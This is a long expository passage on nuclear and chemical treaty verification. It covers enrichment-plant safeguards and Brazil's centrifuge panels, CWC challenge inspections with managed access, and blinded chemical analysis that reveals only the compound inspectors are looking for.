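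The second balance matters most if the operator is secretly making weapons material. From the same tonne of feed, the plant could make about 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the operator hid that and presented the rest as ordinary product and waste, the total weight would be only half a percent short, but the remaining uranium would contain about 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 instead of 7.1. Inspectors therefore have to measure enrichment as well as weight. Weighing is easier, since an operator's main scales are normally accurate to about 0.01 percent, according to Durst and colleagues. Portable radiation instruments, which measure enrichment through the cylinder wall, have an uncertainty of 5 to 25 percent, according to Boyer, so inspectors also send samples to a laboratory.

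These errors can hide small losses, but for low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent), the IAEA only aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within a year. At 4 percent enrichment, that is 1,875 kilograms of product, about 15 times the amount in the example. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of the significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, within a month.

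A more serious weakness of the closed box is that it can miss undeclared uranium. The operator could bring in a second tonne of natural uranium without declaring it, run it through the same cascade and secretly remove the product and waste. The plant would then have made another 123 kilograms of 4 percent uranium. Better scales would not reveal this, because the declared figures leave out the second batch and still balance exactly. The extra product could go to a secret plant, which would have much less enrichment left to do. Boyer calculates that uranium enriched to 3.5 percent has already received 63 percent of the work needed to bring it to 90 percent.

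Inspectors might suspect a second batch if they knew how much the plant was capable of enriching. Engineers measure this in separative work units, which they calculate from the same three streams:

*work = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F))*, where *V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

With weights in kilograms, the example requires about 717 units. A plant that could do 1,434 units in the same period would have the capacity for a second, undeclared tonne. But inspectors would need to know how well each centrifuge performs to estimate that capacity independently, and this is one of the secrets the closed box is meant to protect.

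### From Almelo to a six-country agreement

The dispute over access became acute at Almelo in the Netherlands. Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch enrichment consortium, had started its first two pilot plants there in 1972, one Dutch and one German, according to *The development and experience of safeguards* (1987), a paper on its Dutch and German sites. In April 1973 the IAEA and Euratom adopted a safeguards agreement in Brussels, and Almelo became one of the first problems in applying it.

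In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that one of his inspectors asked to enter an enrichment plant and was refused. Inspectors could work outside, but he said that from there they could not give assurance that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched beyond the declared level.

This led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, named after the six countries that took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The former official remembered negotiating in 1985, but Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, says the project began in November 1980 and ended two and a half years later. The official may have been thinking of implementing the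 agreement, a job he took over from von Baeckmann.

The participants disagreed about access and about whether safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should look for undeclared material at all. West Germany and Japan did not share the American view on the second question. The closed box would be mostly sufficient if safeguards covered only declared uranium, but somebody had to look inside if they also covered undeclared feed.

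Gordon and colleagues wrote their Portsmouth study for the project's team on cascade access. They combined instruments, locations and ways of using them into 290 arrangements, judged 84 worth considering and grouped those into ten strategies. In the most open strategies, inspectors would carry instruments through the cascades every week or month. In the least open, they would put radiation monitors on the roof or look through ports in the wall. Under another option, plant employees would carry sealed instruments around the hall while inspectors waited outside, and electronic devices would confirm where each measurement took place.

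That last option would have protected the technology well, but it left the operator with a lot of control. The study rejected a similar idea, in which employees would carry video cameras, because the employees could misrepresent where they were or what they were filming. It warned that nobody had yet established whether the remaining strategies would work. Still, its estimates suggested a compromise in which inspectors would install fixed monitors and might then need to enter only once a quarter or even once a year.

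*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses American, British and German government documents to reconstruct the talks among the Urenco governments. During the project's first year, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands tried to form a joint position and sometimes failed completely. By late 1981, relations were so poor that Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make a separate agreement with the inspectorates on the rules for the Almelo plant, against British and German positions. The three countries had developed the technology together, so a Dutch decision to open the hall would have affected British and German secrets too.

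Walker accepts that joint ownership may have delayed an arrangement for Almelo. He still thinks the partnership was valuable for non-proliferation in itself, and that the resulting limited-access approach was better than a separate Dutch agreement would have been. Each partner could hold up the talks, but the rules they produced applied to their plants in all three countries.

### How an unannounced visit works

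The project chose what it called limited-frequency unannounced access. The usual procedure, as Durst and colleagues and Boyer describe it, runs as follows:

1. Inspectors ask the national authorities for access to the cascade hall, at a time the state cannot predict. Some countries do not allow such visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.
2. The authorities must let the inspectors in within two hours. Meanwhile the operator can cover sensitive items.
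3. Inspectors walk through the hall under procedures negotiated to protect proprietary information. Whatever route they take, they must be able to see the full extent of the hall and trace the pipes connecting the cascades.
4. They compare the equipment with reference photographs from earlier visits. They look for undeclared places to feed in or withdraw uranium, and for cascades that the operator has newly linked in series.
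5. They may take radiation measurements on the main pipes and wipe surfaces to collect traces of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's criteria also allow them to take gas samples in the hall, but operators and governments seldom agree to this.

The photographs, like other sensitive design information, normally stay on site in a container sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authorities. Governments and operators generally do not allow permanent video cameras in the hall.

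In two hours, an operator could cover an instrument display but probably couldn't dismantle a new set of pipes and remove every trace of the work, so the visits are useful even though inspectors see the machines only from outside. Radiation measurements in the cascade halls were harder to get right, and the 1987 paper on Urenco's plants reports that researchers were still working on problems with them. Operators said they would welcome any method that could quickly and reliably confirm that the uranium was low-enriched, but experts disagreed about whether this was achievable. A later section describes instruments that check this and give a yes-or-no result.

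Durst and colleagues give 4 to 14 visits inside the cascades a year. Boyer gives 4 to 12 for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (one million separative work units). At four visits a year, the average gap is three months, although the IAEA wants to detect a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. Inspectors also work outside the cascades between these visits, and the operator cannot know when the next visit inside will come, but the gap still matters more as plants grow.

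*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates how quickly an operator could use a large plant to make weapons-grade uranium. The model plant has eight units and a total capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. If the operator repiped one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and kept the other seven producing 5 percent uranium to feed it, the plant could make 12 significant quantities a month. With ten days' stored product as additional feed, it could make 17. These figures exclude the time needed for repiping, and the scenarios are only rough guides. Still, once repiped, a plant of this size could produce enough for several weapons between two quarterly visits.

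### Brazil covers its centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil objected to what inspectors would see during these visits. The Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges for the country's new enrichment plant at Resende. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil considered the design unique because it used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and said this gave it a significant commercial advantage. Some critics replied that Urenco had tried the same approach and abandoned it as inefficient.

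Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be enough to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in, so it put up panels around the centrifuges in advance. The IAEA wanted to see more of the machines.

Inspectors visited the plant in April but could not view much of it, according to *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, a report by the Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental organisation. Squassoni and Fite cite reports that Brazil denied access twice in early 2004. When inspectors returned on 19 October, they reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but still not the other components. They came back on 16 November to confirm information about the remaining steps before the plant could start. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow credible inspections while protecting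 commercially sensitive technology.

Brazil's foreign ministry played down the dispute. According to a US embassy cable from that month, published in Scoop's *Brazil and the IAEA*, ministry official Santiago Mourão called the agreement routine and technical. He pointed out that the IAEA already had safeguards agreements covering 35 other Brazilian nuclear facilities.

As Squassoni and Fite understood the compromise, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module's four cascades but would have to redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules. The new casings could hide the bearings, as casings normally do elsewhere, which would remove the commercial reason for separate panels. The IAEA would also use additional seals and surveillance at key points where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil introduced the gas for testing in February 2005.

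Brazil had not accepted an Additional Protocol. In 2004, one Brazilian diplomat said the protocol's extra measures were unnecessary for an open democracy with a strong record of compliance. Brazilian officials suggested that if the country signed a protocol, the protocol would include rights to manage what inspectors saw, like those in the American version.

### Would the panels have hidden a violation?

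Palmer and Milhollin argued in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) that the panels would make the IAEA's job harder, if not impossible. Brazil could connect the centrifuges behind the panels to a hidden supply of uranium and stockpile the extra product, while inspectors believed that the machines were less efficient than they were. Brazil did not have to produce any particular amount, so a low output would not break any rule.

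Palmer and Milhollin calculated that if Brazil reconfigured the plant, it could initially make enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year, and for 53 to 63 by 2014 at the planned capacity. Brazil angrily rejected such estimates and said it would enrich uranium only to the 3.5 percent that its power reactors needed. Palmer and Milhollin found little evidence that Brazil intended to build weapons, although its military had run a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. They worried more about Iran, which could demand the same panels at its own enrichment plant.

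Brazil answered that inspectors could see everything entering and leaving the plant. The IAEA had already accepted shielded centrifuges for several years at a Brazilian navy pilot plant, where it relied on checking what went in and out. Palmer and Milhollin replied that Resende was larger, so the amount of uranium left unmeasured in its equipment could be considerable.

Hidden feed would also be bulky. To make 123 kilograms of extra product in the example above, a cheating operator would have to bring in 1,000 kilograms of feed and remove 877 kilograms of waste. If inspectors can trace every pipe around the cascades, a panel over the bearings does little to help the operator move that material. But if the panel could hide a pipe, cameras at the declared feed points could miss material moving through it. Seeing the pipes and valves in October was therefore probably more useful to inspectors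 than seeing the bearings would have been.

Surveillance of the feed and withdrawal points reveals less about a plant's capacity. Squassoni and Fite note that critics had already made the same complaint about the hexapartite approach in general. The IAEA does not verify how much separation each centrifuge can do, so an operator can understate it and use the spare capacity for undeclared production. Taking down Brazil's panels would have made the machines easier to count, but the outside of a casing does not show how well the rotor inside separates uranium. If a plant had understated its performance from the beginning, inspectors would also have had no accurate production record for comparison.

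Palmer and Milhollin suspected that Brazil mainly wanted to hide where its centrifuge design came from, rather than protect it from industrial espionage. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. The Brazilian science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian. An inspector might have been able to tell where the design came from by looking at the bearings, but that would not have shown whether anyone was diverting uranium.

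On balance, the compromise was reasonable for the first module as long as inspectors could see all the relevant pipes. It protected the one part that Brazil claimed was new, and the required redesign kept the panels from becoming permanent in a much larger plant. However, it did not give the IAEA an independent measure of what the centrifuges could do.

### Watching the cylinders all the time

Since November 2020, the IAEA has used a newer approach at Georges Besse II, a French plant at Pierrelatte, that makes undeclared feed harder to hide without requiring a closer look at the centrifuges. The plant is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. France offered it for IAEA inspection, and Euratom also inspects it. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes the system.

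Under the earlier arrangement, inspectors came every month, and the operator had to keep cylinders on site until the inspectors could check them. During unannounced visits, inspectors also counted the cylinders connected to the feed stations and compared the number with the operator's electronic declaration. Because the cylinders had no unique identification, the comparison showed only that the declared number was right at that moment.

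Now the operator's weighing equipment sends readings from every feed and withdrawal station to a server under the inspectorates' control. Software checks that the uranium entering each part of the plant matches the uranium leaving it. If the operator connects an undeclared cylinder to a feed station, the cylinder's weight falls as it empties and the material balance shows a surplus. The inspectorates can also calculate the enrichment of each product and waste cylinder by combining the weights with readings from the plant's mass spectrometers, which measure the mix of uranium isotopes.

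Continuous readings could also reveal secrets, so the parties agreed that inspectors would receive the station weights only every ten minutes. Vial and colleagues say this limit protects both commercial information and technical details of the centrifuges. Inspectors have no direct connection to the sensors, and the data pass through a one-way link so that malicious software cannot travel from the inspectors' server into the plant.

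The IAEA now spends 60 percent fewer person-days inspecting the plant, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders for the monthly visits. But Euratom has not reduced its effort. Its inspectors maintain the system and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. The reduction might therefore be smaller in a country without a regional inspectorate.

Inspectors still make unannounced visits, partly because they depend on the operator's instruments. Goldston and colleagues point out that the IAEA does not fully control the weighing equipment, so the readings are not completely independent evidence. The weighing stations also would not register a cylinder connected somewhere else, such as inside the cascade hall. During visits, inspectors look for equipment like this and check that the readings reflect what the plant is doing.

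An operator could also take a unit out of the balance by saying it was shut for maintenance, then use the time to change the pipes. If plants often reported maintenance, inspectors could not visit the cascades every time. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest putting seals on the connections an operator would need for the conversion, and flow meters on the main pipes outside the hall. They also propose detectors for hydrogen fluoride gas, which forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes into moist air, as it would if workers cut into the pipes to install new connections. All these instruments would need extremely low false-alarm rates, because an alarm could send inspectors into the cascade hall.

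## Managed access: covering equipment while proving compliance

Brazil's panels are an example of managed access, in which the inspected party negotiates terms that hide sensitive items but still let inspectors determine whether it is complying. The CWC has much more detailed rules for managed access than nuclear safeguards do. These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which one state party can request at short notice at any site in another. The site could be a chemical factory, but it could also be a missile store or an aircraft plant with many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

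### From "anytime, anywhere" to negotiated access

In April 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It would have required states to open any site their governments owned or controlled within 24 hours of a request, with no right to refuse. People called these "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them as a licence for spying, as some American officials had expected.

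In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections after all. Western governments then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors entering their nuclear weapons plants and intelligence stations at a rival's request. The United States also had a legal problem, because its constitution restricts searches of private property.

Britain looked for a solution by holding practice inspections at its own government sites from the late 1980s. John Walker, a Foreign Office arms control official, later summarised the lessons at an expert workshop (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). He reported that owners can allow some access to even the most sensitive buildings if they limit it and prepare the site carefully. This gave negotiators an option between full access and a right of refusal.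 A treaty could require hosts to open every building but let them control what inspectors saw inside.

Walker's other lessons were about behaviour. Hosts gained credibility by being open wherever they had no security concern, but when they seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being steered. Staff who did not know an answer did better to find it than to guess. Paperwork that a site already kept under domestic law could help explain its activities. Inspectors had to concentrate on the areas of concern, look for independent evidence of what the host told them, and avoid spending too much of the visit on their equipment.

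The United States also retreated from its original proposal. In July 1991, with Australia, Britain and Japan, it proposed a version that gave the host more time and more control over access. By 10 August 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) contained an article on fact-finding and a separate annex on confidentiality. The convention opened for signature the following January. Under the final rules, a host can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

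### From the request to the gate

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the two main texts on challenge inspections, Article IX of the convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) and Part X of its Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). Only a state party can request a challenge inspection. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, giving the size and type of the site, the provisions it thinks the other state may have broken, and the information behind its concern. It can tell the Director-General the exact location separately, as long as the OPCW can still give the host 12 hours' notice.

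The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to stop it. Neither the accusing nor the accused state can take part. The accused state therefore cannot block the inspection with the support of only a few allies. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates.

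The Director-General chooses the team, which may not include citizens of either state. The remaining steps run to a timetable that starts when the inspectors reach the agreed point of entry, usually an airport:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
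| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the perimeter and starts monitoring exits itself |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the team inside the requested perimeter |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the accusing state wants inspected. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the original area. This lets the host make the inspectors wait further away, but not remove a building from the inspection. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line becomes final, and the host must still provide access to the area inside the original one.

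Plants that the host has already declared under the convention's stricter categories have less time to prepare. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and at a declared industrial plant the briefing and discussion before they go in may last no more than three hours.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Walker told the workshop that these hours run continuously, including nights.

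At an undeclared site, a host could have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the host's own. After the inspectors take over the exits, they inspect most outgoing vehicles under managed access, but they have no right to search people or private cars, so somebody could still carry out laboratory notebooks or a small flask of nerve agent.

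A production line would be much harder to remove. Moving reactors and pipes takes lorries, which appear in the traffic logs, and chemicals soak into floors and soil. As soon as the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside. The delay therefore protects a small, portable operation much better than a factory.

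### What a host may cover

During the briefing, the host can identify equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. Part X lets the host take measures such as:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- shrouding displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computer systems and turning off instruments that display data
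- limiting sample analysis to whether chemicals in the convention's three schedules, or the products of their breakdown, are present
- asking inspectors to select a certain number or percentage of buildings, or parts of a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors enter certain parts of the site

Some of these measures deprive the inspectors of very little information. A cover over a radar set hides nothing they need, as long as they can tell that the object underneath is not chemical equipment. Logging off a computer deprives them of more, because the machine that holds a secret recipe may also hold the production records that would confirm or contradict the host's account. If only one inspector is allowed into a room, the rest of the team has to rely on that person's memory and expertise.

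Limiting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals protects a company's products well, because the laboratory does not report what else is in the sample (a later section explains how instruments can enforce this). But the analysis can miss weapons made from unscheduled chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody intends it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the schedules list it. Chlorine, a common industrial chemical that armies have used as a weapon, is not in the schedules, so the analysis could find no scheduled chemicals at a site that was filling chlorine bombs. Inspectors who suspected this would need to negotiate a wider test or look for bomb casings and filling equipment.

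### The duty to offer other proof

A host that covers something or otherwise gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clarify the concern in some other way. It must also try to show that any object, building or vehicle it has protected has no connection with the suspected violation. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

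Suppose inspectors are looking for a line that fills shells with nerve agent, and the host has shrouded a large machine in a workshop because it makes parts for a secret aircraft. The host could raise the cover far enough to show that no pipes lead into the machine. It could also let an inspector wipe the floor nearby to test for traces of scheduled chemicals, and produce delivery records showing that the workshop receives metal but no chemicals. Each piece of evidence would be weak alone, but together they would make a filling line very unlikely without revealing the shape of the parts.

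The host must make an effort, but it can meet that duty without satisfying the inspectors. Part X calls for the greatest degree of access, but takes account of constitutional limits on searches and of property rights, which reflects the American concern. It also allows measures necessary to protect national security. Inspectors who suspect that a host is using these provisions to conceal a violation cannot force entry and can only report their suspicion. Their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the OPCW sends it to every state party.

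The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council can consider charging that state for some of the cost.

### Choosing ten buildings out of forty

Random selection lets a host keep most of a large site closed without choosing which parts inspectors see. If one of 40 similar buildings contains a hidden activity and inspectors pick 10 at random, they have a 25 percent chance of entering that building.

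If two buildings contain hidden activities, it is easiest to work out the chance of missing both. The first escapes selection with probability 30/40. If it does, the second escapes with probability 29/39, because 29 of the other 39 buildings remain unselected. So:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (30/40 × 29/39) = about 44 percent*

The same method gives the chances for other numbers:

| Buildings selected | One hidden activity | Two | Four |
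|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |

Selection therefore works much better against a programme spread over several buildings than against a single laboratory. To have a 90 percent chance of finding an activity hidden in just one building, inspectors would have to enter 36 of the 40 buildings, which would leave few of the host's secrets protected.

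These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise the activity once inside. If shrouds and logged-off computers reduce the chance of recognising it to 80 percent, the chance of finding a single activity falls from 25 to 20 percent. The figures also require that nobody moves the activity after the host learns which buildings the inspectors have chosen. Exit monitoring does not prevent this, because it covers only traffic leaving the site. The inspectors would need to enter the buildings soon after choosing them, or watch the roads between buildings.

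The calculation also treats every building as equally suspicious, which may make it too pessimistic. Part X calls the technique random but lets inspectors pick the buildings "of their choice", so they can use what they know. If satellite images or a tip correctly narrowed the search to 15 buildings, choosing 10 of those would give a 67 percent chance of success. A random draw would give the host more protection, because inspectors could not steer towards a building that merely interests them. But the accusing state has usually asked for the inspection because it already suspects something in particular, and a random draw would prevent inspectors from using that information.

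The IAEA has used a similar arrangement at Parchin, a military complex in Iran. In January 2005 Iran let the agency choose one of four areas it had identified as being of interest, and inspectors selected five buildings there. Their samples showed no nuclear material. Six years later the agency reported information about a chamber for explosives tests elsewhere in the complex, outside the four areas. Selection can cover only the places on the inspectors' list, so inspecting more of those areas would not have covered this location.

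### Routine visits to chemical plants

Most OPCW industry inspections involve no accusation, and the two sides agree on much of the procedure before inspectors arrive. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, plants that handle more than a threshold amount of second-schedule chemicals normally have a site-specific facility agreement. Inspectors give these plants 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours. Plants that handle third-schedule chemicals or make other organic chemicals get 120 hours' notice and a visit of up to 24 hours, and they have a facility agreement only if the host state asks for one.

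The rules for Schedule 2 plants list the areas that inspectors normally see, including where chemicals arrive, the feed pipes, the control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. As at an enrichment plant, inspectors follow the pipes and see the most valuable equipment only from outside. Because the company knows this in advance, it can plan around it.

Government escorts help manage each visit. In its guidance, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escort officers both to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise. An escort who only protects information will leave the inspectors with questions, which may lead them to request more access.

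A facility agreement also binds the host if the same plant later faces a challenge inspection. The host must allow unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets and can negotiate only about what lies beyond them. Australian law likewise requires inspection plans to be consistent with the facility agreement (Australian Government, 2014). An undeclared site has no such agreement, so everything is open to negotiation when the two sides trust each other least.

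### Managed access for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's version is in Article 7 of the Additional Protocol. A state may ask for managed access on three grounds:

- to prevent the spread of information that would help somebody make nuclear weapons
- to meet requirements for safety or for the physical protection of nuclear material
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information

These grounds for managed access broadly match the kinds of secret found at an enrichment plant, but they do not include a general claim of national security. The state can tell the agency in advance which places might need managed access. This gives both sides time to agree on covers or routes, and makes a sudden claim of secrecy look more suspicious.

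Article 7 also bars arrangements that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the activities it needs to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. These include resolving questions about whether the state's declarations are correct and complete. The test is whether inspectors can still reach a conclusion, rather than whether the host has made every reasonable effort, as under the CWC. If a panel covers the only pipe that inspectors could check to resolve their question, the host has to move the panel, even if the design behind it is valuable.

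The protocol is less strict about places the state has never declared. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location it specifies, but if the state is unable to provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. The firm rule therefore helps inspectors most at declared sites. At a suspected secret site, their position is closer to that of OPCW inspectors.

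The larger difference is that IAEA staff request access themselves, so no government has to accuse another. Partly for this reason, their visits are a regular part of the agency's work, whereas a challenge inspection would be a diplomatic event. IAEA staff normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting elsewhere on the same site.

### Nearly thirty years without a request

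No state requested a challenge inspection between the CWC's entry into force in April 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request had become public by the end of November 2026. By 2002, as Tucker notes, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

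The allegations against Sudan are a current example. In March 2026 the UK government, in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, pressed Sudan to release the findings of its own investigation into reports of chemical weapons use. By July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in checking American allegations against its army.

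On 23 November the OPCW's Director-General said that some states had already asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX and that the organisation had offered technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. The report also cited a *Washington Post* investigation into an alleged secret stockpile of chlorine weapons. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) reported that the Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of the month.

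A request for clarification gives the accused state up to 10 days to answer in writing. This may settle an honest misunderstanding, but it lets the accused state choose the evidence. The next step is up to governments. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded them that the organisation's staff cannot initiate any investigation under the convention.

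Exercises are therefore the main evidence about how a challenge inspection would work. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held them, some with OPCW representatives. Tucker thought the exercises constructive but pointed out that each used a team of about ten people, while a large industrial or military site might need far more.

His workshop therefore worked through a fictional case with 30 inspectors and a chemical complex of about 700 acres. The first problems were getting the team there and paying for the inspection. In the scenario, two airlines flew to the country daily, but each had room for only ten inspectors per flight that week, and no other aircraft were available. The OPCW had no separate fund for the inspection, so it would have had to cut routine visits to pay for it.

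The OPCW has continued to train for the task. In the year to July 2025 it ran a workshop on challenge inspections for 16 people, and 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. Its staff have gained field experience in Syria and in countries such as Britain, Germany and Ukraine. Outside Syria, though, most of the governments had asked for help and wanted the inspectors to find something. Such missions test how well inspectors take samples and handle evidence securely, but not how well they negotiate with a host that wants them to leave.

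Many governments have not completed the paperwork for a rapid visit. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 states parties had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had sent no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Staff turnover adds to the difficulty because the OPCW normally limits inspectors to seven years, although it can now rehire some. In November 2026 the organisation was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, as Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

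Practice inspections can show whether inspectors can reach a site, finish within 84 hours and work around covered equipment. At secret sites, they can also show how much an honest host can reveal. They show much less about how a dishonest host would behave, because participants face no sanctions or public disgrace if inspectors find a violation. A useful trial would hide a simulated violation and record how often inspectors found it under different restrictions. Without such results, nobody can say how far each protection in Part X lowers the chance of detection.

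### The cost of refusing and the cost of asking

Critics can fairly argue that managed access shelters violators. The host decides what to cover, can delay entry for days and may cite national security, and nobody can overrule it on the spot. The inspectors may well leave without proof. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find anything as clear as filled chemical munitions, and would more realistically find a pattern of anomalies.

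Refusing access is itself evidence of a violation, because an innocent host can usually find another way to clear itself. The fewer innocent hosts that would fail to do so, the stronger the evidence. As an invented example, suppose that a government initially sees a 20 percent chance that a site is in violation, and that 80 percent of violators would fail to give a satisfactory explanation. If half of innocent hosts would also fail, a failure to explain raises the probability of a violation only to 29 percent. If just 10 percent of innocent hosts would fail, it rises to 67 percent. The British practice inspections mattered because they showed that even very sensitive buildings could be opened in some form, which made secrecy a less believable excuse.

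That reasoning works only if other governments are willing to act on it. The Executive Council can recommend measures after an inspection, but its members may accept a poor excuse from an ally. No host has ever had to refuse access during a challenge inspection, so the political consequences of refusing are unknown.

The risks of requesting an inspection have deterred governments so far. Tucker lists the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. An accusing state also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, especially when the host has had days to clean up the site. Open Nuclear Network (2024) concluded from cases under the chemical and biological weapons conventions that even asking for clarification, a milder step, creates a very public platform that states could misuse. It found that building confidence privately was easier than resolving concerns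 in public.

Managed access can probably help a small laboratory hide a violation if its owner acts quickly. It helps a factory much less, because a factory leaves traces and needs many explanations. Removing the protections would help inspectors at small laboratories, but states accepted inspections of any site only because they could protect their secrets there, and a stricter rule would not make governments more willing to request an inspection. Letting the inspectorate request access itself as a routine part of its work, as in the nuclear arrangement, would probably be more useful. Governments would then not have to accuse one another, but they would first have to let an international staff choose which of their sites to enter.

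## Instruments and samples that answer only one question

Covering a machine can hide it from inspectors, but some compliance questions require a measurement, and a good measurement usually reveals more than inspectors need to know. For example, a chemical analysis that detects nerve agent in a sample can also identify the ingredients of a new pesticide. One solution is an instrument that takes the full measurement but releases only the answer inspectors need. OPCW inspectors can use this method at chemical plants, and the IAEA gained a similar test for enrichment plants. Physicists have since tried to extend the idea to nuclear warheads.

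### How a blinded chemical analysis works

OPCW inspectors analyse samples at the plant with a portable instrument that combines gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. Plant staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The analysis then follows the steps in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026):

1. A gas carries the vaporised sample through a narrow tube called a column. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they come out at different times.
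2. The instrument gives the molecules of each compound an electric charge and breaks them into fragments.
3. It sorts the fragments by mass and records how many there are of each. The resulting pattern, the mass spectrum, works much like a fingerprint.
4. Software compares the spectrum with a database of known chemicals.

In "open" mode, the chemist at the instrument can examine everything it detects, including solvents, by-products and half-finished product. A trade association official quoted in Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* argued that this would reveal how a company makes its products and that competitors might obtain the details. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, the possible loss of business secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries in accepting the CWC. In 1995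 Steve Stein, a NIST scientist, began developing software to deal with the problem.

The software, called AMDIS, separates the spectra of compounds that leave the column at almost the same time and compares each one with the OPCW's database. It can also use the time a compound spends in the column to help distinguish chemicals with similar spectra. The US Department of Commerce (2006) explains in guidance for American companies that AMDIS counts a compound as identified if the match exceeds 80 percent, and displays only the compound the inspectors are looking for. Tucker adds that in "blinded" mode the operator can neither see nor record the raw data.

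Suppose a sample contains a solvent, a secret pesticide ingredient and thiodiglycol, the ink chemical that can be turned into mustard gas. The chemist would see all three in open mode, but only thiodiglycol in blinded mode. The screen would not show how much thiodiglycol there was, because the method establishes only whether a chemical is present above the detection limit of about 1 to 10 parts per million.

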